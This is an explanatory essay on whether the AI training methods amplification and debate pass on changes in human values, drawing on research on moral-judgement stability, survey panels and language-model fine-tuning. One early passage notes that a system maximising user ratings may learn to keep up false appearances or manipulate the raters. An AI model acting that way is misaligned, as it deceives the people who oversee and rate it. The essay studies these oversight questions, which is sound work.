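# Do amplification and debate inherit changes in human values?

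## What are amplification and debate, and where does human judgement enter them?

Amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems on tasks that a person cannot check unaided. Both came out of OpenAI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described amplification, in which a person works through a hard question with the help of many copies of an AI assistant. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge picks the winner.

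Amplification and debate both rely on human judgement to determine what counts as a good answer, and human judgement changes. Someone who accepted a practice two years ago may object to it today. An AI system trained on that person's answers might pick up the change, keep reproducing the older view, or exaggerate the change. Which of these happens depends largely on where the method uses human judgement, and on whether it does so once or repeatedly.

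Amplification and debate both address the problem of how to get a training signal, the labels or scores from which a system learns how well it is doing, for tasks that are too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge unaided. For easy tasks, a person can supply the signal by demonstration, for instance by labelling a photograph. For somewhat harder tasks, a person can recognise success without being able to produce it; Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. Christiano and colleagues mention economic policy and the security of a large computer network as tasks "beyond human scale", where one person can neither do the work nor understand enough of it to grade it. Waiting for results is possible but slow, since someone comparing two designs for a public transit system would get new data only after ten years. Training on an easy substitute such as reported user satisfaction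 is unsafe, because a system that maximises the ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate the people who give them.

### Amplification

The Overseer is the person, or the model standing in for a person, whose judgement trains or checks an AI system. In amplification, H stands for the human Overseer. In Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, H first trains an assistant, A[0], by a cautious technique such as imitation, so that A[0] does roughly what H would do. Amplify(H, A[0]) is then a larger system made up of H, many copies of A[0], and aids such as external memory.

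Suppose H is deciding where to go on holiday in January. H might ask one copy which places are warm then, another what each trip would cost, and a third how soon a new passport could arrive. The copy working on cost can split its task into flights and lodging, so no single copy has to solve the whole problem. H reads the answers, decides that warmth is worth a few hundred pounds more, and chooses Bali.

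This arrangement is slow and expensive, so the next step is distillation: training a faster model to reproduce the answers of the amplified person. The faster model becomes the new assistant and the cycle starts again, which gives the rule

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n])).

Cotra compares the cycle to AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go by searching many moves ahead and then training its network to predict the search's choices. The rules of Go determine who has won, but Christiano and colleagues stress that amplification has no such external standard. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H coordinates the copies, and the assistant has to learn the goal along with the skill.

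If A[0] is useless and H always consults two copies, A[1] imitates one person, A[2] imitates three, and A[n] imitates 2ⁿ − 1, which is 1,023 after ten rounds. All of them are H, with the same knowledge and priorities. Researchers call the imagined limit HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with access to a machine that answers exactly as that person would, given access to the same machine. This forms a tree of copies of H who pass each other sub-questions. The tree may be infinite, so nobody can run it, but it describes what the distilled assistants are supposed to approximate.

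In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, H asks a fixed number of sub-questions, seeing each answer before choosing the next sub-question, and then writes a final answer. To save human time, they train a second model, H′, on these transcripts to predict H's sub-questions and final answers. H′ then produces most of the training data in H's place.

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" reports tests of amplification on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program stood in for the human, H, and answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, while a system trained directly on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. The amplified system learned almost as quickly as the directly trained one, without ever seeing the correct answers to the full questions. These results are good evidence that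 the training loop can be stable, but they provide no evidence about changing values, because a hand-written program has no values and never revises how it splits a problem.

### Debate

Debate starts from the same kind of question and gives the person a smaller job. Irving and colleagues define the game in five steps:

1. Both AI systems see the question.
2. Each states an answer; the two answers may coincide.
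3. They take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss and each side plays to win.

In a holiday example from Irving and colleagues, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose it. The first debater then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point. The exchange follows only one of very many possible lines of argument, but if both debaters are strong, each will have picked the objection most likely to succeed, so the outcome is evidence about the other lines. This reasoning depends on the claim, which Irving and colleagues call empirical, that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute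 a lie.

They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classes problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Unaided, H can solve only the problems in the class P. If it can also check a proposed solution, the class becomes NP. With alternating moves, the first debater wins question q when

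∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, when there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement, and so on, that ends with H's approval. If the number of moves may grow polynomially too, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. A weak judge could thus, in theory, supervise far stronger debaters.

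Irving and colleagues say that this is only an analogy. It also assumes that H is a fixed function, which returns the same verdict whenever it gets the same debate. If a person's standards change between spring and autumn, they are a different function in each season, and the theorem applies to each function separately. Later theory has addressed a different problem, which is that the original scheme could require an honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed this out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

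The original debate experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs were given the whole image. One claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a neural network that received only those pixels. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels chosen in debate. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. Irving and colleagues trained the judge beforehand and kept it fixed, which was a sensible way to isolate the effect of debate but leaves open what debaters do when the judge's standards change.

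### The points at which judgement enters

Human judgement enters amplification in several places and debate mainly in one. In both, a model can take over much of the person's work.

| Point of entry | Method | What the person decides | What can stand in for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sub-questions | Amplification | Which considerations get any attention | H′, and later the assistant |
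| Answering sub-questions | Amplification | What the early assistants learn to say | The current assistant, A[n] |
| Combining the answers | Amplification | How much each consideration counts | H′, and later the assistant |
| Judging the exchange | Debate | Which side gave the most true and useful information | A reward predictor |
| Training the stand-in | Both | Which human decisions the model learns to predict | None at the outset |

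Values are easiest to see when H combines the answers to sub-questions. In their example of comparing two transit designs, Christiano and colleagues note that H has to decide how to compare benefits and what kinds of risk to accept. But values also affect the other stages. One sub-question on their list is which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. If H never thought to ask it, the recommendation would barely take those passengers into account. Another is how much we care about the present compared with the future. The answer is a value judgement, but an assistant gives it to H as one finding among many.

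In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Stuart Armstrong argues that human preferences are underdefined and contradictory, and that H will settle many of the contradictions while working, without any principle for doing so. If he is right, the procedure partly creates the values it transmits. One reply to his post is that the assistants don't need to learn all of H's values as long as they learn corrigibility, here meaning a disposition to help the user and leave the user in control.

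A debate judge works from an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." What counts as "useful" depends on the judge's priorities. A judge who has come to care about the emissions from long flights could read the exchange about Bali, accept every factual statement in it, and still decide the other way. The debaters choose the considerations that they expect to move this judge. In amplification, H, or a model of H, picks the sub-questions, whereas in debate an opponent trained to win picks the point of attack.

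Irving and colleagues expect a reward predictor, a model trained to forecast the human judge's decisions, to replace the judge in most debates. They propose to check the predictor by showing the same debate to it and to a person. This shows how well the predictor matches that person at that time. If nobody repeats the check, people's judgements can change and the predictor can stop matching them without any visible failure.

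Designers also exercise judgement when they write the judge's instructions or choose the range of training questions, before any Overseer answers anything.

### Frozen and renewed human sources

A human source is frozen when designers collect judgements once and use that snapshot as a fixed training target. The digit judge and the hand-written program in the amplification experiment were both frozen. A source is renewed when the procedure consults people again in each round.

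Amplification looks like a renewed method. Armstrong observes that there is always a human in the loop, because H takes part every time A[n+1] replaces A[n]. Readers of Cotra's post nonetheless disagreed over her pseudocode. One wanted to rewrite it so that the amplified system took over as overseer after the first round; another answered that H is always the same, an ordinary human who has access to a better assistant each time. The second reading fits the formula, but "the same" can mean the same person or the same judgement. If the rounds lie a year apart, it would be more exact to write

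A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(Hₙ, A[n])),

where Hₙ is the Overseer as he or she judges in round n. With a frozen source, every Hₙ is identical. With a renewed one they may differ, and the formula alone does not reveal whether the difference is an improvement.

Christiano and colleagues updated H′ continuously because the assistant's answers change as it learns, and H′ has to keep learning how H would react to them. If a living person played the role of H, these updates would also pick up any change in that person's priorities, and nothing in the procedure distinguishes such a change from a reaction to new answers.

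A system can also stop receiving new human judgements once it is deployed. Irving and colleagues point out that a trained debater can give its answer directly, without a debate or a judge. Amplification likewise stops splitting questions into sub-questions once training ends. A system might therefore be trained on human judgements collected afresh every week, then spend years answering questions using judgements no newer than the last week of training.

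Some newer proposals include continued training. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) proposes to account for changing values by realigning a human-level model to people at regular intervals, on tasks that people can still judge. That model would then solve and grade the pieces of harder tasks. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) also provides for training during deployment, but to keep the system honest. This may not keep its values up to date, because a system could report facts faithfully and still weigh them as its judges did some years before.

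### How far the two methods have come

Much of the recent literature treats both methods as research programmes. When OpenAI announced the amplification work, Christiano and Amodei wrote that later versions were likely to include feedback from actual humans. Seven years after the original paper, Mai and colleagues judged that having humans split tasks is hard to scale to complex problems, and proposed that a reasoning model do it instead. Their paper is a roadmap without experiments, and it depends on the hypothesis that a system will behave well if its parts do. In their own example of how this can fail, an agent that competently asks each guest for preferred restaurants and books tables might book a table at every restaurant named before it looks for one that suits everybody.

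Debate has received more attention recently. Buhl's text, from the UK AI Security Institute and partners, sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system will not cause egregious harm, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The argument requires that the agent is good at debate, that being good at debate implies honesty, that the agent stays honest throughout deployment, and that the setting tolerates some errors. Buhl also lists open research problems to solve before the case would be convincing. Work continued with *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) and, in October, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). This work does not establish whether AI companies use debate or amplification to train their products.

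### Five causes of one changed verdict

Whether a system should follow a change in its Overseer's judgement depends on the kind of change. In an invented example, an Overseer is asked twice, eighteen months apart, whether an airport may use face recognition to check passengers at the gate. She says no the first time and yes the second. The division of the possible causes of such a change into five is provisional, made for comparing amplification and debate.

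The facts may have changed while her values stayed the same. Perhaps she objected because the equipment made far more mistakes with some passengers than with others. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, 2019) cites a finding of such a gap in several commercial programs for classifying gender, which had an error rate of 1% on white men and up to 34% on black women. If an audit of the airport's new equipment finds no such gap, she can accept it on the same principle that led her to object before.

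In the other cases, the facts about the airport are the same on both occasions. She may have noticed that she never minded a guard comparing her face with her passport photo, looked for a difference that mattered to her, and dropped her objection when she found none. This is reasoned revision, a change in values caused by reasons or experience that the person endorses. Or she may have unlocked her phone with her face every day for eighteen months until the objection wore off, and have no argument for why she changed her mind. This is value drift, a gradual change in values that reasons do not explain.

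Value corruption is a change in values that comes from manipulation, pressure or unfamiliar situations, and that the person would reject if they saw how it happened. For example, the briefing she read before answering might have come from the equipment's manufacturer, which had left out every complaint, and she would withdraw her yes if she knew. Finally, the second answer may be noise. She may have been tired, or the question may have been worded slightly differently, and she would have said no again the next morning.

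A designer has good reason to treat these cases differently. When the facts have changed, the system should learn the new fact and keep the value. If it copies only the verdict, it may approve face recognition at another airport, where the equipment still fails some passengers. Most designers would want the system to adopt reasoned revisions and apply them widely, since the reason that moved her applies to stadiums and office buildings as well. They would want to keep out corruption, both for her sake and because a system that copies manipulated verdicts rewards the manipulator. For noise, the designer should ask her again and average the answers. Drift is the hard case, because one can argue that these are her values now and nobody else is entitled to overrule them, or that a change without reasons gives no ground for preferring the later view to the earlier one.

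The borders between the five histories are not sharp. Irving and Askell warn that facts and values cannot be cleanly separated when building a model, and people can invent reasons for a change that happened gradually, without their noticing. The training data may not help either, because if it records only her verdicts, all five histories appear as a no followed eighteen months later by a yes.

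## How much do moral judgements change, and how soon does a model of them go out of date?

Researchers have studied how often real people reverse a moral judgement, as the Overseer in the airport example did, by asking them the same question several times. The most detailed studies cover a week or two and concern one problem, the allocation of donated kidneys. Longer-term evidence comes from national surveys that question the same people every two years. People often reverse a hard judgement within days, yet after two years very few seem to have changed their minds for good. Both findings can be true if most of the short-term reversals do not last.

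A model that stands in for a person, such as H′ in amplification or the reward predictor in debate, can be wrong because the person has changed since training or because their answers were never stable. Training on new answers helps the model keep up with the change, but those answers will be as unstable as the old ones.

### The same patients, asked again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which patient should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs, three meant to be easy and three meant to be hard, appeared in every session. The order of the patients and their features changed each time to make the pairs harder to recognise. Many participants dropped out, which left 19 in a first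 study and 52 in a second.

In the second study, participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on easy pairs and 86 to 88% of the time on hard ones. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer to a repeated pair. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (about 14 seconds against 9 on one hard pair), so haste does not seem to explain the changes. Reversals were more common when the two patients scored nearly the same on the participant's own priorities. Boerstler and colleagues cite similar rates from work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong on whether to sacrifice some people to save others, in which 8 to 20% of participants switched sides.

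*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with many more people. Of the 1,410 participants, the analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Sessions took about 22 minutes each and were about 45 hours apart. People who completed all five did so over a little more than eight days.

Each session again had 60 pairs, six of which appeared twice in every session. Eight features described each patient, including the number of child dependants, the years of life a transplant would add and the number of past violent crimes. In one repeated pair, patient A had no dependants, did not drink, had no criminal record and was obese. Patient B had three dependants, one drink a day, two past violent crimes and a normal weight. The patients were otherwise the same.

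Keswani and colleagues measured steadiness in two ways. Response stability concerns the repeated pairs. For participant i and pair S, the dominant response is the patient whom i chose at least half of the time, and

RS(S; i) = (times i chose the dominant response for S) / (times i saw S).

A person who always picks the same patient scores 1, and the lowest possible score is 0.5. On average, people departed from their more common choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Answers were most stable on pairs in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

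A departure rate of 20% is larger than it looks. Someone who tossed a coin at each of ten presentations would score about 0.62 on average, a departure rate of 38%, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. So 20% is a little more than halfway from perfect steadiness to coin-tossing.

Model stability concerns the way a person decides, as far as a statistical model can capture it. Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each participant's answers from each session. They then compared the models from two sessions, j₁ and j₂, on a random set T of 10,000 new pairs:

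MS(j₁, j₂; i) = E_T[(p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)].

Here p_obs is the share of pairs on which the two models choose the same patient, and p_exp is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. Stability tended to be lower for sessions further apart, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.12).

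A low score does not prove that the person changed. In a similar comparison by Boerstler and colleagues, models of one person's separate sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. The researchers also trained models on different samples of answers generated from a fixed rule, under which the kidney went to whoever had waited longer, then, if the patients were equal, to whoever had more elderly dependants, and so on down a list. These models agreed only 88% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine a rule exactly. So about 12 of the 20 points of disagreement would appear even for a perfectly consistent person. Boerstler and colleagues take the rest as evidence that participants changed how they decided, but it could also arise if people kept the same priorities and sometimes made mistakes in applying them.

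They also report that models of different people agreed on 73 to 75% of pairs, which suggests that one person's judgements in different sessions are only slightly more alike than the judgements of different people. But the comparison is uneven, because the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions, while the models of one person's sessions learned from a single session each. With equal amounts of data, the gap would probably be wider.

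### Errors in models trained on the answers

Keswani and colleagues split their participants into four groups at the median of each measure. About half of the participants therefore count as unsteady, however steady the whole sample is, so the group sizes do not show how common unsteadiness is.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from successive sessions | People | How their choices developed |
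|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Steady | Unsteady | 49 | Did the same, but started with a more complex way of deciding |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Weighed many features throughout, with little change |
| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 | Weighed the most features and shifted the weights considerably |

The measure of complexity is the entropy of the feature weights. It is zero for someone whose judgements depend on a single feature and highest, at ln 8 (about 2.1), for someone who weights all eight equally.

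Three kinds of AI model then predicted answers that they had not seen in training. One was a neural network that gives each patient a score and picks the higher. It was trained on one participant at a time, and its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. A second neural network, a standard classifier, gave a similar result. For GPT-2, a small language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was only 5 points. But GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups, including the steadiest, so the smaller difference does not mean that it predicted unsteady people's answers better.

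Keswani and colleagues tested whether the models went out of date by training the scoring network on one session and measuring its errors on later ones. For the least steady group, errors rose significantly when the network was trained on session one, three or four. The rise was not quite significant when it was trained on session two (p = 0.06). Errors rose less for the other groups.

Based on a rough estimate from the coefficients in the appendix, the error rate of a network trained on the first session rises over the next 240 comparisons by about four percentage points for the least steady group and about two for the steadiest. This assumes the regression uses natural logarithms. The least steady group's error rate was already roughly a quarter at the start, so most of the error over the eight days was there from the beginning and ageing added a little.

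Noise of a constant size in a participant's answers can't by itself explain the rise in error, because a network trained on the first session would then do as badly in the second session as in the fifth. Participants may have changed their priorities over the sessions, or they may have tired of the questions about kidney patients and answered more carelessly, which would also make them harder to predict.

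### Why choices alone cannot separate revision from noise

The study's design rules out some of the explanations that a designer would have to consider in the airport example. The patients were fictional and their features stayed the same, so the facts did not change, and nobody was trying to persuade the participants between sessions. The remaining explanations are reasoned revision, value drift and noise.

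Keswani and colleagues discuss why some participants came to rely on fewer features. One explanation is mental fatigue. After a few hundred patients, it is less work to look only at the years of life gained. A designer might then prefer the earlier answers, which people gave while still considering all the information on the screen. Another explanation is that people form their preferences by choosing. They start with a complicated rule, find out what matters to them and drop the rest, which would make the later answers the better guide. Both explanations predict the same choices, so a model that copies the latest answers would be the same whichever explanation is true.

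The link with difficulty does not settle the matter either. Keswani and colleagues observe that reversals were more frequent on pairs that a participant found difficult, and they argue from this that the instability is more than random noise. Yet the Bradley–Terry model, which they use to measure difficulty, predicts the same pattern from noise alone. In that model,

ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ_F β_F (A_F − B_F),

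where A_F and B_F are the two patients' values on feature F and β_F is the weight that the person gives to it. If the weighted difference is 2, the person chooses A 88% of the time. If it is 0.5, the figure falls to 62%. The weights are fixed in both cases, and the person still reverses more often when the patients are close. Some of these people may simply be indifferent between the two patients, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, in which case alternating between them is consistent with a stable set of values.

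Unfortunately, designers most need the close cases, because that is where they can see what makes a person switch from one patient to the other. They learn little from easy cases that they could not have guessed. Pooling many people's judgements does not always help. In one of the hard pairs, participants chose one patient 52.9% of the time, and individuals departed from their own usual answer about 14% of the time, so Boerstler and colleagues warn against treating the slim majority as a settled preference.

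Response stability pools reversals within a session with reversals between sessions, and data that separated them would help. A participant who reverses within one 22-minute session has probably not revised a moral principle, so reversals within a session could serve as an estimate of noise, and any excess between sessions would point to something more lasting. Keswani and colleagues also recommend asking people for their reasons, and at the end of the fifth session they did ask participants to describe their strategies. Such reports need checking too, because the people with the steadiest answers used few features but tended to report that more had mattered.

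None of these figures allows a projection over decades. A reversal rate of 10% within a week does not imply that half of a person's judgements will have changed in a few months, because noise does not accumulate over time. Two answers given thirty years apart contain as much noise as two given on consecutive days, plus any real change. A fortnight also leaves little time for events that might change someone's view of transplants, such as a relative's kidney failure. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and their answers may differ from those of doctors or patients.

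### When standards move between two rounds of ratings

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) directly tests what happens when developers tune a system to judgements collected at a single point in time. It concerns the quality of research ideas, so it bears on moral judgement only by analogy. The participants were 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University, 21 of them faculty members. Each rated seven ideas in a first round and seven in a second, a median of 23 days later. Six of the ideas in each round came from an AI system. The seventh, a control, came from a recent paper in the participant's field and was the same in both rounds, though participants did not know that an idea would recur.

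After the first round, Zhang and colleagues fitted the system's automatic evaluator to the human ratings. They then used it to pick six ideas for the second round from the same pool of 100 candidates per participant. On a ten-point scale, ratings of the AI ideas rose by 0.29, while ratings of the control idea, whose wording had not changed, rose by 0.44. Without the control, a developer would normally report the 0.29 rise as an improvement. After subtracting each participant's change on the control from their change on the AI ideas, Zhang and colleagues found an average difference of −0.156, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.766 to 0.454.

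The paper concludes that the gain from tuning was transient, but its data do not establish this. The interval includes both zero and the original 0.29. The rise in the control's rating could also be due to chance, since its interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01. Each participant had only one control idea, and ratings of it were only moderately repeatable, so the correction adds considerable noise. Nearly half of the ideas in the second round had already appeared in the first. With those removed, the gain was 0.57 before correction and 0.12 after it, and the corrected figure is again indistinguishable from zero. A safer conclusion is that the control was needed to show that the 0.29 might reflect a change in the raters.

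The participants' priorities seem to have been steadier than their scores. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much weight eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, carried in the overall rating, and found no significant change between rounds. A general rise in generosity matters to a system that learns from absolute scores, but it matters less when a person compares two answers, because it raises the scores of both. A change in the weights would be more serious, since it could change which answer the person prefers.

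### Change over years and generations

Over longer periods, the question is whether a changed answer stays changed. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a survey of adults in the United States. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey interviewed three groups of people three times each, two years apart.

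Kiley and Vaisey compare two accounts of how person i arrives at an answer y at time t. In the active updating model,

yᵢₜ = yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + vᵢₜ,

people start from their last position and add whatever has influenced them since, vᵢₜ, so that each change becomes the new starting point. In the settled dispositions model,

yᵢₜ = Uᵢ + vᵢₜ,

they have a lasting tendency, Uᵢ, which they acquired earlier in life. Current influences push the answer away from it for a while, and then it returns.

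Two interviews cannot distinguish these accounts, because either can produce a changed answer. A third interview can. If people update, the second answer is the best guide to the third and the first adds nothing. If they have settled dispositions, the first and second answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimate

E(yᵢ₃) = α + φβyᵢ₂ + (1 − φ)βyᵢ₁,

in which β measures how predictable the third answer is and φ how much of the prediction comes from the second answer. A φ of 0.5 means settled dispositions, and values closer to 1 indicate updating.

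One of Kiley and Vaisey's examples is whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have given the new answer again at the third interview by chance. In fact 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey count the difference, about 18 people or less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This undercounts lasting changes, because some of the people who had changed for good would have been among the 129 anyway. If everyone with a lasting change kept the new answer and the others split evenly, the number comes to 37, which is 1.6% of the sample and only about one in seven of those who switched.

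This question showed more updating than most. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating on 75 of the 183 questions, about 40%. For most questions, less than 1% of people made a lasting change over two years, and the figure never exceeded 5%. Updating was sometimes concentrated among the young. For instance, the evidence for updating on general political views and on whether most people can be trusted disappeared after the age of 30.

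Among the exceptions, the question with the highest φ concerned confidence in the federal executive branch. Almost all the updating came from the group whose first two interviews fell on either side of the change of president in 2009. Those people may have applied the same standards to a new administration, in which case the facts changed rather than their values. The answers on gay rights are more likely to reflect a change in values. All six questions on the subject showed updating, during years when leading politicians were also changing their positions. The survey does not record why people changed their answers, so we cannot tell how much of the change was due to argument.

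Public opinion can change even when individuals do not, because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. This is called cohort replacement. In a 1972 survey, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey attribute the recent shift on legalising marijuana mainly to cohort replacement, and the shift on gay marriage partly to individuals changing their minds.

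The method has limitations, most of which would hide change. Errors in recording or understanding a question look like temporary change and pull φ towards 0.5. If the whole population moves in the same direction by the same amount, the constant α absorbs the movement. Four years is also a short part of a life. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six long-running panels, contrasts the stability found in short panels with growing evidence that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. It proposes a model in which early experience has a strong, lasting effect but later change remains possible. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* traces part of the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change, when it would be more useful to ask how much.

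The survey results suggest two ways a model trained on human judgements can lag behind people's present values. A model of one adult's answers on a familiar issue may disagree with that person 11% of the time after two years, as on the abortion question, but retraining would remove only one or two percentage points of that disagreement. A model of public opinion can also go out of date because the population changes. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of adults are replaced each year, and that 40% of those who leave approve of some practice, compared with 70% of those who arrive. Approval then rises by 0.6 percentage points a year, or six points in a decade, even if nobody changes their mind. Checking the model against its original participants would not reveal this shift.

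### Which judgements a language model copies

So far, a model's age has meant the time since people gave the answers it learned from. Large language models learn from different sources in several stages, and their answers need not come from the most recent source. Developers usually train a model first on large amounts of text, then on example answers that it learns to reproduce (supervised fine-tuning), and then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference optimisation).

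In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) investigated which of these later stages determines the positions a model takes. They use "value drift" to mean any shift in a model's expressed values during training, not gradual change in people. They took four open Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters and saved copies at intervals during training. Each copy answered 550 questions five times, on 11 topics such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92%.

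The average probabilities of the three stances make up the model's "value" on topic T. Drift magnitude is the change in the probability of a stance s between two points in training,

M = v_after(T)_s − v_before(T)_s,

and drift time is the fraction of the training stage that passes before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest level.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances early and sometimes by a lot, even though neither dataset was designed to teach values. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its probability of taking a neutral stance rose by only 0.01, while its probability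 of taking a supportive one rose by 0.15. These changes match the data, since Bhatia and colleagues classified 72% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive.

Preference optimisation with two widely used data sets changed models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which fits most of their results, but on climate change one algorithm raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.27 and another by 0.20. They attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers in a pair usually took similar positions and differed in style or length, so the choice between them taught the model little about values.

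To test this explanation, they generated two opposing answers to each of 9,453 prompts and marked either the supporting or the opposing one as better. The results now depended on the algorithm. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which rewards preferred answers but penalises distance from the earlier model, barely changed the model's stances on immigration. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised support by 0.53 when support was the preferred stance. When opposition was preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards it, because the fine-tuned model had rarely taken that position before. A third algorithm, SimPO, produced smaller shifts than DPO. PPO also moved the model further when the penalty was weaker.

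New human judgements therefore do not necessarily update a model. Suppose a company collects fresh comparisons every year, but annotators mostly choose between two answers with the same position on immigration. The model may learn from their choices to write more concisely, but those choices contain almost no information about whether annotators' views on immigration have changed. The model will tend to keep the stance from its fine-tuning data. To update that stance, the company would have to revise the fine-tuning examples, or collect comparisons between answers that take different positions and use an algorithm that lets those comparisons change the model's stance.

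The fine-tuning data may not record human judgement at any particular date. The chatbot in the WildChat conversations was GPT-3.5, and Bhatia and colleagues suggest that its tendency to give neutral answers explains why models trained on those conversations were neutral too. If so, the models inherited a position that GPT-3.5's developers had encouraged. The experiments did not compare the same people's judgements in different years or examine the initial training on text, so they do not directly measure how far models lag behind changes in human values. But they do show why the date of the latest human feedback is a poor guide to the age of a model's values.

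## Does amplification pass on changes in the people it imitates?

Amplification passes on changes in its Overseer's judgement after a delay, because each new assistant learns partly from a person and partly from an older assistant. The delay depends on how much of each answer still comes from the person. Christiano and colleagues could not measure this delay in their experiments because they used a hand-written program as the Overseer. The claim is therefore based on the structure of the method, arithmetic with invented figures, and a long argument between Paul Christiano and his critics Stuart Armstrong and Wei Dai.

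### Judgements of different dates in one tree

When the Overseer takes part in every round, each new assistant learns from Hₙ, the Overseer as they judge in round n, working with copies of the previous assistant. Suppose again that A[0] is useless and that the person always consults two copies of the assistant. A[1] then imitates H₀ working alone. A[2] imitates H₁ with help from two copies of H₀. A[3] imitates H₂ with help from two copies of H₁, each of which consults two copies of H₀. After ten rounds, the tree contains 1,023 simulated people, of whom 512 are H₀. If the rounds were a year apart, about half of the simulated people would judge as the Overseer did nine years before the version at the top.

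The age of the lower layers makes no difference to a question such as what a camera costs. It does matter if the person at the top asks the assistant how much privacy should count in a decision of this kind and adopts the answer, because that answer comes from earlier years. Let p be the share of the final weight on privacy that comes from the person at the top, while the rest comes from the assistant. If vₙ is the weight that people give to privacy, as against convenience, at the start of round n, and mₙ is the weight that A[n] gives to it, then

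mₙ₊₁ = p vₙ + (1 − p) mₙ.

With p = 1, each assistant copies people's latest judgement. If the designers freeze H, no new judgement comes in and the model stays at v₀. With p between 0 and 1, each assistant combines people's latest judgement with the previous model's output.

In an invented example, the weight people give to privacy starts at 0.60 and rises by d = 0.03 a round. Training an assistant takes one round, so people's weight has risen by 0.03 by the time it is ready. Lag is the difference between people's present values (here vₙ) and the values a model has learned from them (mₙ), or vₙ − mₙ.

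| Rounds completed | People's weight on privacy | Lag, H frozen | Lag, H renewed each round | Lag, mixed with p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The figures in the last column follow from subtracting the model's new weight from people's new weight:

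Lₙ₊₁ = (vₙ + d) − [p vₙ + (1 − p) mₙ] = (1 − p) Lₙ + d.

Each round removes a share p of the old lag and adds d. The lag stops growing when the two balance, that is, when pL = d, so

steady lag = d / p = 0.03 / 0.2 = 0.15.

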